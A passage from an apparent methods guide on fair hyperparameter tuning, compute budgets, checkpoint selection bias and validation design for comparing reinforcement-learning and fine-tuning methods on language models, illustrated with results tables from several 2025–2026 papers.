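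If the best value lies at the end of the grid, the grid is too short. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) give an example in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, although it involves supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on C-STANCE, a classification task, with two seeds per learning rate, and measured how many of the model's earlier correct answers on other tasks it kept. They released their code.

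| Learning rate | Gain on the new task, in points (± standard error) | Earlier correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 12.0 ± 0.1 | 97.0% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.3 ± 5.1 | 94.7% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10.5 ± 1.9 | 89.6% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.7 ± 0.5 | 82.2% |
| 10⁻⁵ | −2.1 ± 0.9 | 32.9% |

The lowest learning rate tested did best, so the next run should use 3 × 10⁻⁸. The dip at 3 × 10⁻⁷ is probably noise. A standard error of 5.1 from two seeds means the two runs were about 10 points apart, so one of them may have gone badly. Such a run could mislead a team that stopped extending the grid at the first drop.

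The sweep next covers coefficients that belong to the method, such as the KL weight or the clip range, using the best learning rate so far. These coefficients can shift the best learning rate, so the two neighbouring rates are worth rerunning at the end.

Unclear wording in a paper can add another dimension to the sweep. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, copied a GRPO recipe from Bauer and colleagues, who report an effective batch size of 8 without stating whether they count prompts or responses. With eight responses per prompt, a training step could use one prompt or eight. Chaudhry chose eight prompts, or 64 responses. A team that can't resolve the ambiguity from code or by asking the authors should run both readings, each with its own learning-rate grid, because the best rate often depends on the batch size. This doubles the number of runs from five to ten. Other ambiguities need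 no extra runs, such as which of the two standard-deviation formulas to use when there is no KL penalty.

Runs that test different interpretations of a method count towards its tuning budget. Suppose a team tries three interpretations of a new method at five learning rates each, but tries the baseline at only five learning rates. If all 20 configurations were equally good and scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of the 15 would still beat the best of the five by about 0.6 points on average. The baseline should therefore get ten more runs, perhaps to tune its own coefficients.

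### Four kinds of budget

A budget can mean the number of runs, sampled rollouts or optimiser steps (updates to the weights), or the total compute, usually in GPU-hours. Equalising one of these between the method and the baseline often leaves large differences in the others.

Chaudhry's study, published in October 2026 with its code, compares GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), a simpler method that samples responses, keeps the ones the verifier accepts and trains the model to imitate them. Since GRPO in effect skips prompts whose responses all score the same, its advantage might come only from the prompts it uses. To test this, Chaudhry used both methods to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a model that has only been pretrained, on the same three sets of arithmetic puzzles: 100 easy prompts, 100 of mixed difficulty, and the 73 mixed prompts that the model solved on some attempts but not all.

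RFT got nine tuning runs on each set, covering three learning rates and three training lengths, or 27 in all. GRPO got none and used Bauer and colleagues' recipe with small changes.

| Prompts and method | Tuning runs | Rollouts | Optimiser steps | Training tokens | GPU-hours | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, RFT | 9 | 19,200 | 6,920 | 47.2 million | 53.1 | 65.9% |
| Easy, GRPO | 0 | 19,200 | 300 | 12.4 million | 18.5 | 74.3% |
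| Mixed, RFT | 9 | 19,200 | 1,992 | 15.9 million | 31.0 | 69.6% |
| Mixed, GRPO | 0 | 19,200 | 300 | 23.0 million | 32.0 | 78.8% |
| Sometimes solved, RFT | 9 | 14,016 | 1,664 | 13.4 million | 26.3 | 66.9% |
| Sometimes solved, GRPO | 0 | 19,200 | 300 | 20.6 million | 29.4 | 77.8% |

The rollout, step and token counts are for one final run. Accuracy is averaged over three seeds, and the GPU-hours cover all three seeds plus tuning and evaluation, but not sampling RFT's rollouts.

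GRPO scored higher than RFT on every set, by 8.4, 9.2 and 10.9 points. On the easy prompts, the two methods used the same number of rollouts, but RFT made 23 times as many updates and trained on almost four times as many tokens. On the mixed prompts, also with equal rollouts, RFT trained on about 30% fewer tokens than GRPO.

Giving both methods the same number of tuning runs would also have made their compute unequal. RFT samples its responses once and can reuse them in every tuning run, while GRPO needs 19,200 new rollouts each time. If each tuning run took as many GPU-hours as a final run, nine GRPO runs per set would have taken about 200 GPU-hours, compared with 253 for the whole study.

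Tuning only the losing method makes the ranking more convincing, since the extra runs can't have produced GRPO's lead. If RFT had won, the same design would have shown very little. The design also can't show how large the gap would be between two well-tuned methods. And GRPO was not entirely untuned, because its recipe came from earlier work on the same kind of puzzle and included whatever tuning Bauer and colleagues had done.

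The RFT sweep also has weaknesses. Two of the three winning configurations lay at the edge of the grid, where one used the longest training and the other the lowest learning rate, and Chaudhry did not extend the grid. The validation set had 100 problems, so each score had a standard error of nearly 5 points. All the scores lay between 57% and 67%, so picking the best of nine was partly luck.

More importantly, the sweep varied only the learning rate and training length. RFT kept every correct response, so easy prompts dominated its data, and only 595 of the 7,961 responses it kept from the mixed set came from hard prompts. It also sampled only from the untrained model. Even after tuning, it hardly improved on that model's 67.3%. When Chaudhry resampled from the improving model, in three rounds on the 73 prompts, RFT recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points without further tuning. Chaudhry cites two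 studies in which similar methods that resample at every iteration came close to GRPO, and concludes, as the evidence here suggests, that the result applies only to this version of RFT.

The sweep caught a bug. In the first attempt, up to 36% of RFT's validation responses hit the length limit because the code did not train the model to produce the token that ends a response. Chaudhry fixed this and restarted the sweep. A team that gave RFT a single run and little attention might have mistaken the bug for a weakness of the method.

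In *Beyond Normalization*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead gave each method the same number of training steps. Their method, PACED-RL, predicts which prompts the model will solve about half the time and trains on those. A competing method, LILO, finds such prompts by sampling responses to four times as many prompts as it needs. After 150 steps on mathematics with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, both averaged 40.1% on five benchmarks, compared with 37.2% for GRPO. But LILO used four times as many rollouts as PACED-RL or GRPO, as Kim and colleagues report. PACED-RL also trained on up to 128 stored responses per step in addition to its 1,024 new ones, so it trained on up to 12.5% more responses than GRPO.

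For programming tasks, Kim and colleagues stopped every run after 40 hours. LILO did poorly there because running tests on all the extra programs took so long. The model and the tasks were also different, so the change of budget may not fully explain the result.

The right unit depends on the paper's claim. If a paper claims that its method learns more from each response, the method and baseline need the same number of rollouts. If it claims faster training, GPU-hours or elapsed time is a better measure. Reporting all four units takes little extra work because the training software already logs them.

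### Baseline methods in a competitor's hands

Researchers who propose a method usually run the baselines themselves and tend to tune them less than their own method. This can happen without bad faith. They have often spent months on the new method, and they seldom report the trial runs from that time in the paper. They also look for a bug when their own method scores badly, but tend to accept a bad baseline score because they expected it.

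*The Model Knows Another Way* (Cui, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes its baseline tuning more openly than most papers. Its method, PSRA, has the model attempt a problem under several strategy instructions and spends more rollouts where they seem likely to be informative. The paper compares PSRA with LUFFY, BREAD and HINT, which guide the model with expert solutions or hints. For each baseline, the researchers took settings from its public code or paper where they could, made three tuning runs and kept the configuration with the best validation score. Every method got an average of 22 rollouts per prompt and the same number of updates.

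With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, PSRA averaged 36.9% on the mathematics benchmarks, and HINT, the best of the three competing methods, averaged 35.7%. Cui and colleagues don't report how many configurations of PSRA they tried, so it is hard to know how much of the 1.2-point difference comes from the method itself. Their ablations cover nine other variants, though ablations are not necessarily tuning. They also note that the competing methods vary substantially from run to run, so three runs are few for finding good settings. The 22 rollouts exclude the sampling PSRA needs before training to discover its strategies.

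Cui and colleagues did not tune plain GRPO separately, but gave it PSRA's learning rate, KL weight and other shared settings so that only the method would differ. GRPO reached 34.6%, just 0.7 points above the untrained model. Perhaps GRPO can't do much with these data, or perhaps the settings suited PSRA better. A learning-rate sweep for GRPO would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

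Giving every method identical settings is fair only if the methods respond to those settings in the same way. In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) treat identical settings as the definition of a fair test. They compared more than 12 ways of training a small number of weights instead of the whole model, all at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Standard LoRA, the most common of these methods, averaged 42.5%, while two variants, DoRA and PiSSA, averaged 46.6% and 0.2%. The paper attributes PiSSA's collapse to a basic conflict with reinforcement learning. That may be correct, but a learning rate too high for PiSSA could also cause a collapse, and they tested other learning rates only on standard LoRA.

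Published defaults can also be a poor fit for a new setup. Kim and colleagues ran two competing methods, FlowRL and MoPPS, with their original code and default hyperparameters, and re-implemented a third, LILO, from its description. FlowRL scored below GRPO with both mathematics models, possibly because its defaults didn't suit the new setup, which limited responses to 3,072 tokens. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Cui and colleagues link to the code for their own methods in their implementation appendices.

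A team reproducing someone else's paper has an advantage in making a fair comparison because it invented neither the method nor the baseline. It can give both the same number of tuning runs and the same debugging effort, and it can first check the baseline against the results in its original paper.

### The expected best score after n trials

Two methods can have equal budgets and still be ranked differently at another budget. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the best validation score that a team could expect after n trials, for each value of n. Suppose a sweep produced N validation scores, sorted from lowest to highest as v₁ to v_N. Then

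$$E[\text{best of }n]=\sum_{i=1}^{N}v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^n\right]$$

The term (i/N)ⁿ is the probability that all n trials score v_i or lower, if each trial is a random draw with replacement from the N scores. Subtracting the next term gives the probability that v_i is the best of the n.

If a method's hyperparameter sweep produces scores of 40, 42, 43, 44 and 51, a single trial has a 0.2 probability of getting each score, so its expected score is the mean, 44. With three trials drawn with replacement, the probabilities that each score is the best are 0.008, 0.056, 0.152, 0.296 and 0.488, and the expected best score is 47.1. (Drawing without replacement gives 48.1.) Another method that scored 45, 45, 46, 46 and 46 would do better than the first with one trial, at 45.6, but worse with three drawn with replacement, at 45.9.

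| Trials | Scores of 40, 42, 43, 44, 51 | Scores of 45, 45, 46, 46, 46 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.0 | 45.6 |
| 2 | 45.9 | 45.8 |
| 3 | 47.1 | 45.9 |
| 5 | 48.6 | 46.0 |

The steadier method is better than the erratic one if a team can do only one run, but worse if it can do three. Dodge and colleagues found a similar reversal in sentiment classification, where logistic regression had higher expected accuracy than a neural network for up to about ten trials and lower expected accuracy after that.

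The formula assumes that the trials are random draws from one search space, so it does not apply to a hand-picked grid. It is also sensitive to single scores. Nearly all of the erratic method's advantage comes from its score of 51, so if that score came from a lucky seed, the reversal did too. Repeating the best configuration with new seeds would test this.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) published enough detail in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* to apply the formula to reinforcement learning. They used a learned reward model to train Zephyr-7B to give safer answers, with 13 runs each for GRPO and PPO. They list the main settings and the largest gain in reward for every run.

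| Gain in reward | GRPO | PPO | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average run | 2.03 | 1.62 | 0.40 |
| Expected best of three | 2.09 | 1.87 | 0.22 |
| Best of all 13 | 2.12 | 2.08 | 0.03 |

Judged by their best runs, PPO and GRPO look nearly equal, but GRPO looks much safer for a team with only one attempt. But PPO's low average may partly reflect a less well-chosen grid, since its runs covered different learning rates, batch sizes and sampling temperatures. Two GRPO runs with identical listed settings had gains of 2.104 and 1.909. That difference is almost as large as the range across all 13 GRPO runs, so chance or an unlisted setting mattered about as much as anything varied in the sweep.

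Cho and colleagues also reported a complete sweep of 36 fine-tuning runs, covering three models, two tasks, three learning rates and two seeds. They averaged over the two seeds, which leaves 18 results, including the failures. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, in all six combinations of model and task, the model lost accuracy on the task it was being trained on. The study's main comparisons use the same rate with a different training setup, and there Qwen3-4B gained almost 28 points on C-STANCE. Without the full sweep, a reader might have taken 10⁻⁵ for a safe default.

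### Predicting large runs from small ones

Few teams can afford a sweep at full scale, so they compare short runs and hope that the ranking holds. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to make this more reliable by fitting a curve to the early part of a run:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{mid}/C)^B}$$

R is validation accuracy after compute C, R₀ is the starting accuracy and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. If R₀ is 30%, A is 60%, B is 1 and C_mid is 4,000 GPU-hours, the curve predicts 45% accuracy at 4,000 GPU-hours and 54% at 16,000.

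The study behind the ScaleRL recipe used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Its predictions are for accuracy on 1,000 prompts held out from the training data, so a good fit doesn't guarantee a good score on a test benchmark.

In a sweep, it is useful to separate the performance ceiling from the speed of improvement, because short runs mostly measure speed. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover ScaleRL, reports that longer responses and larger batches raised the ceiling but slowed early progress. A sweep of short runs would tend to lead to rejecting both.

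The practical difficulty is the amount of compute required. Khatri and colleagues generally excluded the first 1,500 GPU-hours of a run from their fits. That is about six times the compute used in Chaudhry's whole study, ignoring differences in hardware.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that performance usually plateaus only late in training, beyond the reach of most teams. It compares a curve that levels off with a straight line against the logarithm of compute, where each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the observed part of the runs almost perfectly, with an average R² above 0.99, so a good fit can't show which is right. They must eventually diverge because the straight line has no ceiling. Predictions were highly reliable up to twice the fitted compute in mathematics and less so in coding and planning, where training was noisier. After a sweep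 of short runs, this supports continuing several of each method's best configurations to full length instead of only the leader.

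## Choosing configurations and checkpoints on validation data

A sweep can leave a team with dozens of candidate models, since every configuration produces a series of checkpoints. If the team picks the winner on the same problems that supply its published score, that score will tend to be too high. The usual protection is to keep three separate sets of problems: a training set, a validation set for choosing, and a test benchmark for reporting the result. The order of work is then:

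1. Train every configuration in the sweep.
2. Choose a configuration and a checkpoint on the validation set.
3. Freeze both choices, along with the evaluation settings.
4. Retrain the chosen configuration with fresh seeds.
5. Score the new models on the test benchmark, once.

The baseline method goes through the same steps. If the team changes a setting because the test result is disappointing, the test benchmark has become a second validation set, and the team needs a new test benchmark.

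A run can win a sweep through two kinds of luck. The validation problems may happen to suit it, or its seed may have produced a better model than that configuration usually does. Testing on a separate benchmark removes the first kind of luck but not the second, because a model from a lucky seed really is better and will also do well on the test. That is fine for a team that wants to release the model. But a claim about a method is about what the next run will produce, so supporting it requires retraining with fresh seeds.

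Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, trained Qwen3-14B to understand implied meaning and released their code and models. The model gained an average of 5.5 points on three benchmarks in their main results, and an average of 4.9 points across three independent training runs. The difference is small enough to be seed noise, but the three-run average is the better target for a reproduction.

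### How picking the best inflates a score

Suppose a sweep has nine configurations, all with a true accuracy of 50%, and their validation scores vary independently by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The expected score of the best one is

$$50+1.485\times 2\approx 53$$

where 1.485 is the expected value of the largest of nine draws from a standard normal distribution. The winner looks about 3 points better than it is. This is selection bias, and it needs no mistake in the training or scoring. If the team ran the baseline method only once, the new method would appear to lead by 3 points even if the two were equally good.

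Also choosing the best checkpoint within each run inflates the winning score further. If each of the nine runs saves ten checkpoints, the team picks the best of 90 scores. If all 90 varied independently, the multiplier would rise from 1.485 to about 2.47, and the winning score would be 4.9 points too high. Checkpoints from the same run share many errors, so the actual inflation is between 3 and 4.9 points.

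Selection is still useful when the configurations really differ. Suppose their true accuracies are normally distributed with standard deviation τ and the noise has standard deviation σ. On average, the real share of the winner's lead over the average configuration is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

If the standard deviations of the configurations' true scores (τ) and of the validation noise (σ) are both 2 points, the highest-scoring of nine configurations appears to be 4.2 points above average, and half of that lead is real. If τ is 6 points and σ is still 2, 90% of the lead is real. Selection bias therefore matters most late in a sweep, when the team has already dropped the bad learning rates and is choosing among settings that work about equally well.

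### Choosing on the test set

Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues (2025) report the main comparison in *SPG* under two selection rules. They worked with a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens several at a time instead of writing from left to right. Calculating the exact probability of a response in such a model takes too much compute, so their method, SPG, uses a lower bound on that probability for responses with positive advantages and an upper bound, or a mixture of the two bounds, for those with negative advantages. They released their code and re-implemented one competing method, UniGRPO, whose code was not public.

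For its main results, the paper tests each model every 100 steps and reports the checkpoint with the highest average test accuracy. It also uses test accuracy to choose β, a setting in the upper bound, from three values. In an appendix, the paper splits each test set in half, chooses checkpoints on one half and reports scores on the other. It describes repeating only the checkpoint selection, so β was presumably still chosen on the full test set.

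The table shows the mixture version of SPG, averaged over three response lengths.

| Benchmark | SPG, chosen on the test set | SPG, chosen on a validation half | Lead over the best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.0% | 82.3% | 3.0 points, then 2.6 |
| MATH-500 | 38.4% | 36.5% | 2.0 points, then 1.6 |
| Countdown | 69.9% | 68.0% | 19.3 points, then 19.6 |
| Sudoku | 90.0% | 90.0% | 27.0 points, then 28.1 |

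The leads hardly change, because every trained model benefited from having its checkpoint chosen on the test set. The untrained base model had no checkpoints to choose from and scored 31.7% on MATH-500 both times, so SPG's gain over it fell from 6.7 points to 4.8. Some of that fall may be chance, since the new test half has only 250 problems. Applying one selection rule to every method keeps their ranking reasonably fair, but it does not correct the gain over the base model, which reproductions often try to match.

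Selecting β mattered on Sudoku but not on GSM8K. On Sudoku, the three values gave the mixture version 90.0%, 84.6% and 55.2%, a range far too wide to be noise. On GSM8K, all three gave 83.1%.

A reproduction can also score below or above the published result because the two teams picked checkpoints differently. Wang and colleagues reran two competing methods, D1 and WD1, with their official code. On MATH-500 with responses of 256 tokens, WD1 scored 37.4%, above the published 34.4%. They attribute their generally higher WD1 scores to the original team evaluating fewer checkpoints. D1 scored 36.0%, below the published 37.2%, but the D1 paper reports the best checkpoint separately for each response length. When Wang and colleagues picked a checkpoint for 256 tokens alone, D1 scored 37.8% with no new training.

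### One set of runs under three rules

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), a study from Salesforce, tests how much the selection rule matters across 24 runs. It examines tree-structured training, in which the program branches a response partway through and judges the step where the branches split by comparing their outcomes. The researchers compared two new rules for placing the branches with two baseline rules, using three models on mathematics and coding. They promise to release the code on publication.

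In one study, researchers measured accuracy every 20 steps and reported the checkpoint with the best average across the benchmarks. They then recomputed every result using the best checkpoint for each benchmark, and again using a fixed step for all runs in a group. Choosing the best checkpoint for each benchmark raised the average score over the fixed step by 1.98 points for the baseline rules and 1.71 for the new ones. Selecting checkpoints this way helped the baselines slightly more, so it can't explain the new rules' lead.

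One of the new rules had the highest mathematics average on all three models, at both the best checkpoint and the fixed step. Smaller differences depended more on the choice of checkpoint. On mathematics with OLMo-3-7B, the two new rules scored 23.3% and 22.2% at their best checkpoints but tied at 21.2% at the fixed step. In coding with Qwen3-4B, one of the new rules led at the best checkpoint, but a baseline led at the fixed step.

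The increases of 1.98 and 1.71 points are only partly selection bias. If a run peaks and then declines, its earlier checkpoint really is better. The study can't separate the two effects because it chose and scored its checkpoints on the same problems.

### Removing or replacing the selection problems

A team that has used part of a benchmark for selection can leave that part out of the final score. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI-Math*, trained vision-language models on one problem at a time and chose checkpoints using 96 problems from MATH-500 and 96 from We-Math, a set of visual mathematics problems. Their main results cover the full benchmarks, including those 192 problems. They acknowledge the possible bias and also report scores on the remaining 404 MATH-500 and 1,644 We-Math problems. The paper links to a project page but does not mention a code release.

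The bias in the full scores is probably small, since the selection problems make up 19% of MATH-500 and 5.5% of We-Math. If selection raised the scores on those problems by 3 points, the full scores would rise by about 0.6 and 0.2 points, compared with reported gains of 1.0 and 1.9 points for the 8B model. The published percentages imply that the final 8B model solved 86.5% of the MATH-500 selection problems and 86.9% of the rest. For We-Math, the figures are 69.8% and 73.7%. These results show no sign of large inflation, although the selection problems may have been harder, which could hide it.

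OlympiadBench was not used for selection, so its results are cleaner evidence. The 2B model gained 5.2 points on it, the 8B model gained 0.9, and the 4B model did not improve.

Park and colleagues avoided the overlap by building a new selection set. They ran their question generator again, sampled 100 questions for each of six types of implied meaning, and discarded any that also appeared in the training data. They saved a checkpoint after every update and kept the one with the highest score, choosing the later one if there was a tie. They did not use the four benchmarks in their main results to choose the checkpoint.

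Their scoring method is a weakness, though. The original, untuned model judged the answers used for selection, and it had also supplied the reward during training. It agreed with human labels on 80 of 100 examples. If training teaches a model to write answers that this judge wrongly accepts, selection will favour the checkpoints that do this most. Using a different judge, or human marks on a sample of answers, would make the selection more independent of the training reward.

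### Whether choosing a checkpoint helps

The gain from selecting a checkpoint can be smaller than it appears on the data used to select it. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) studied 75 completed fine-tuning runs with 1,038 checkpoints. For each run, they split the test problems in half, picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better on the half used to pick it but only 0.05 points better on the other half, so almost all of the apparent gain was selection bias.

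They then tested three rules on separate validation data. The table shows each rule's gain over keeping the last checkpoint, in points, with 95% intervals.

| How the checkpoint was chosen | Mathematics, 60 runs | Commonsense questions, 12 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Highest validation accuracy | +0.01 (−0.33 to +0.35) | +0.09 (−0.06 to +0.22) |
| Most agreement with the other checkpoints' answers | +0.15 (−0.08 to +0.37) | +0.12 (−0.03 to +0.28) |
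| Lowest validation loss | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) |

Neither of the first two rules clearly outperformed using the last checkpoint. Chang and colleagues call these results inconclusive and do not claim that the rules are equivalent. Given the intervals, though, an average gain of more than about 0.4 points is unlikely. Results varied more across individual configurations; on mathematics, choosing by accuracy helped in nine of 19 and hurt in ten.

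Selecting checkpoints by validation loss gave worse results than using the last checkpoint. A paper that compares its selection rule only with validation loss could therefore report a gain of 0.7 to 1 point without improving on the last checkpoint.

These were short supervised runs, and reinforcement learning can fail much more severely. In the training-inference mismatch study described earlier, one run improved for 280 steps and then lost most of its accuracy. In *ReSI-Math*, the 4B model solved its training problem in 10 of 16 attempts at the start of its second stage and in none by step 200. The selection rule kept the checkpoint from step 100. A validation set is useful for catching failures like these, even if it can't reliably rank several good checkpoints.

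### How many validation problems are enough

The standard error of a single validation score is calculated in the same way as for a test score. Selection depends on the difference between two models, though, and that is less noisy when both answer the same problems. If they have about the same accuracy and exactly one of them is right on a fraction d of the n problems, with one response to each, the standard error of the difference is

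$$SE_{diff}\approx\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The table assumes an accuracy of 60% and a d of 15%, which is plausible for two checkpoints from the same run.

| Validation problems | Standard error of one score | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8.7 points | 6.8 points |
| 100 | 4.9 points | 3.9 points |
| 300 | 2.8 points | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 1.2 points |
| 6,000 | 0.6 points | 0.5 points |

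With 100 validation problems, a team can recognise a collapsed run but can't tell whether one good checkpoint is 2 points better than another. A 1-point difference equals two standard errors only with about 6,000 problems. Sampling several responses per problem removes only part of this error, as with test scores.

More validation data leads to better choices, but the benefit is modest if the candidates are similar. When Chang and colleagues increased the validation set for mathematics from 32 to about 300 examples, the checkpoint they selected by validation accuracy scored 0.32 points higher on the test set. For commonsense questions, increasing it from 32 to 1,024 examples raised the test score by 0.87 points.

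A large validation set can also require a lot of computation. Scoring ten checkpoints from each of nine configurations on 1,000 problems takes 90,000 responses. Training nine GRPO runs of the size Chaudhry used would take 172,800 rollouts, so validation would add about half as many again. One way to reduce this is to score every checkpoint on 200 problems, drop those that are clearly behind, and score the rest on 1,000 new problems. Because these problems are new, luck on the first 200 doesn't affect the final scores.

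### Repeated use and overlap with training

A validation set gradually loses its independence as a team keeps using it. If the team chooses a learning rate, then a KL weight, then a prompt using the same 1,000 problems, each choice favours settings that happen to suit those problems. With equally good candidates and independent noise of 2 points, the best of nine scores 3 points too high, the best of 90 scores 4.9 points too high, and the best of 900 about 6.4. Because this bias grows slowly, the validation set can still be useful for choosing settings, but its scores become less and less suitable for reporting.

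Teams can easily underestimate how many comparisons they make on validation data. In *ReSI-Math*, each model was trained in three stages of up to 700 steps, with a checkpoint every 50 steps, so up to 42 checkpoints per model were scored on the same 192 problems. Each stage after the first also started from the best-scoring checkpoint of the previous stage. A team can limit the problem by counting every model it scores and holding back part of the validation set for the final choice.

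A validation set that contains training problems rewards memorisation and will tend to favour longer training or higher learning rates. Removing exact copies is not enough when the data contain several versions of the same question. Chang and colleagues trained on MetaMathQA, which contains rewritten versions of existing problems, so they kept all versions of an original question on the same side of the split. Their 305 validation examples for GSM8K came from only 244 original questions, so they provided less information than 305 unrelated examples would have.

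Wang and colleagues found a similar risk in Sudoku, where different puzzles can have the same completed grid. They split the data by solution, so a model could not solve a test puzzle by recalling a grid from training. Park and colleagues removed repeated questions from their selection set, but the remaining questions came from the same generator as the training data and could closely resemble it. In general, the split should separate whatever the model could memorise, such as questions, solutions or code repositories.

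### Which validation data a transfer claim permits

Suppose a team trains a model on mathematics and claims that the gain carries over to chemistry. The base model scores 42% on chemistry, and the team has two checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Mathematics validation | Chemistry validation | Chemistry test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 200 | 60% | 46% | 45% |
| Step 600 | 66% | 40% | 41% |

If the team chooses the checkpoint using mathematics validation data, it keeps step 600 and finds a loss of 1 point in chemistry. If it uses chemistry validation data, it keeps step 200 and finds a gain of 3 points. The team can honestly report either result, since neither choice used the test questions. Choosing on mathematics, the source domain, shows how chemistry performance changes when someone trains on mathematics and has no chemistry answers to check against. Choosing on chemistry, the target domain, shows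 whether mathematics training can produce a model that is better at chemistry, given enough chemistry answers to identify it.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) studied this distinction for image classifiers in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, and released their test software, DomainBed. They compared three ways of choosing a model:

- **Source validation** uses held-out data from the training domains.
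- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** withholds each training domain in turn, measures how well each configuration does on the missing one, and then retrains the best configuration on all of them.
- **Target validation** uses data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle, because a real user would not normally have such data. They allowed it to judge only the final checkpoint of each configuration.

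The choice of validation data can determine whether a method appears to work. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested methods on several datasets, including Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour is a misleading clue to the label. On this dataset, Invariant Risk Minimization beat ordinary training by about 10 points when models were chosen on validation data from the target domain, but by about half a point when they were chosen on data from the source domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method for handling new domains is incomplete without a rule for choosing the model.

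Researchers who claim that a language-model method transfers without target data should choose everything on the source domain, including the learning rate, prompt and stopping point. If they have several source domains, leave-one-domain-out validation is closer to the real problem, but it multiplies the number of training runs. Validating on target data is reasonable when users will have their own labelled examples, provided the researchers disclose it and give the baseline method the same access. For a fair comparison, they should then also consider training directly on those examples.

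Park and colleagues chose checkpoints on questions from their own generator and tested them on four outside benchmarks, so their results are evidence of transfer without data from the target benchmarks. The SPG results come from models chosen on the same benchmark used for reporting, even in the version that uses separate halves for selection and reporting.

### A selection rule to register before the runs

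Writing the selection rule down in advance prevents a team from changing it after seeing which version favours its method. For their commonsense experiment, Chang and colleagues froze the protocol before training and chose all the checkpoints before evaluating any model on the 4,000 test questions.

The following rule would suit a reproduction of a mathematics method. The numbers are examples, and a team should adjust them to its budget. The team could publish the rule with a timestamp, for instance in a public code repository.

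1. **Data.** Set aside 1,000 validation problems from the same source as the training data. Keep all versions of a question on one side of the split. Name the test benchmark and do not run any trained model on it until the last step.
2. **Sweep.** Train nine configurations of the new method and nine of the baseline method for the same number of steps, with one seed each. Save ten checkpoints per run.
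3. **Scoring.** Use one prompt, temperature, length limit and verifier for every checkpoint. State how missing answers and verifier crashes count.
4. **Checkpoint.** Keep the last checkpoint unless an earlier one is better by more than three standard errors of the difference. In that case, keep the best earlier one.
5. **Configuration.** Choose the configuration whose kept checkpoint has the highest validation score. If others are within one standard error of the difference, choose the one closest to the paper's settings, or to the library defaults for the baseline method.
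6. **Retraining.** Train the chosen configuration of each method with five new seeds and stop at the chosen step. Restart runs that crash because of hardware, but keep every run that finishes, however low its score.
7. **Test.** Score all ten new models and the base model on the test benchmark once. Report every score, the average difference between the methods and its interval.

The threshold in the fourth step is deliberately high. With 1,000 problems and disagreement on 15% of them, three standard errors is about 3.7 points, so the rule catches a collapse but is not triggered by small fluctuations. With nine earlier checkpoints in each run, one could too easily pass a threshold of two standard errors by chance.

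Fixing the checkpoint's training step, as the sixth step does, assumes that the new runs behave like the one in the sweep. If some runs collapse early and others late, the team can instead apply the checkpoint rule to each new run separately, using the validation set. Either version is acceptable if the team registers it in advance and uses it for both methods.

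## Whether gains carry over to unseen problems and new domains

A method can win fairly on its own benchmark and still be a poor choice for other problems. In a new setting B, the useful quantity is the method's lead over a tuned baseline method there:

$$\text{lead}_B = S_B(\text{new method}) - S_B(\text{tuned baseline method})$$

where S_B is the score in B. Papers often report the gain over the base model instead, because that takes only one training run. But if a new method gains 5 points in B and GRPO would have gained 8, GRPO is the better choice there, even though the new method's gain carried over.

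### Trained models and retrained recipes

"Transfer" can refer to a trained model or to a training recipe. To test whether a model transfers, a team might train it on mathematics and then run the same weights on chemistry questions. To test whether a recipe transfers, the team would train the original base model on chemistry with the new method, either copying every setting from the mathematics runs or doing a new hyperparameter sweep for both the new method and the baseline.

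These experiments can give different answers. In the following invented example, the base model scores 42% on chemistry.

| Chemistry experiment | New method | GRPO | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained on mathematics | 44% | 45% | −1 |
| Retrained on chemistry, settings copied from mathematics | 50% | 54% | −4 |
| Retrained on chemistry, new sweep for both methods | 57% | 55% | +2 |

The new method beats the base model in every row but leads GRPO only after a new hyperparameter sweep. Trailing GRPO with copied settings is weak evidence against the method, because that run shows how risky the published defaults are in a new domain. The sweep is the better measure of what the method can do there. Testing the mathematics models matters most to someone who wants one model for many tasks.

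New settings also differ in how far they are from the training data. For a method trained on programming problems, the closest setting is new unit tests for those same problems. New problems from the same source are further away, and other subjects are further still.

### Self-Distillation Policy Optimization

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* and released their code. SDPO is designed to provide a finer training signal than GRPO, which gives every token in a response the same advantage.

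SDPO is a form of self-distillation, so the same model is both teacher and student. The student writes a group of responses, as in GRPO. The teacher also sees some extra information, f, such as an error message or a correct response from the same group, but it writes nothing new. The program only calculates how likely the teacher finds each possible next token at every position in the original response, and trains the student to match:

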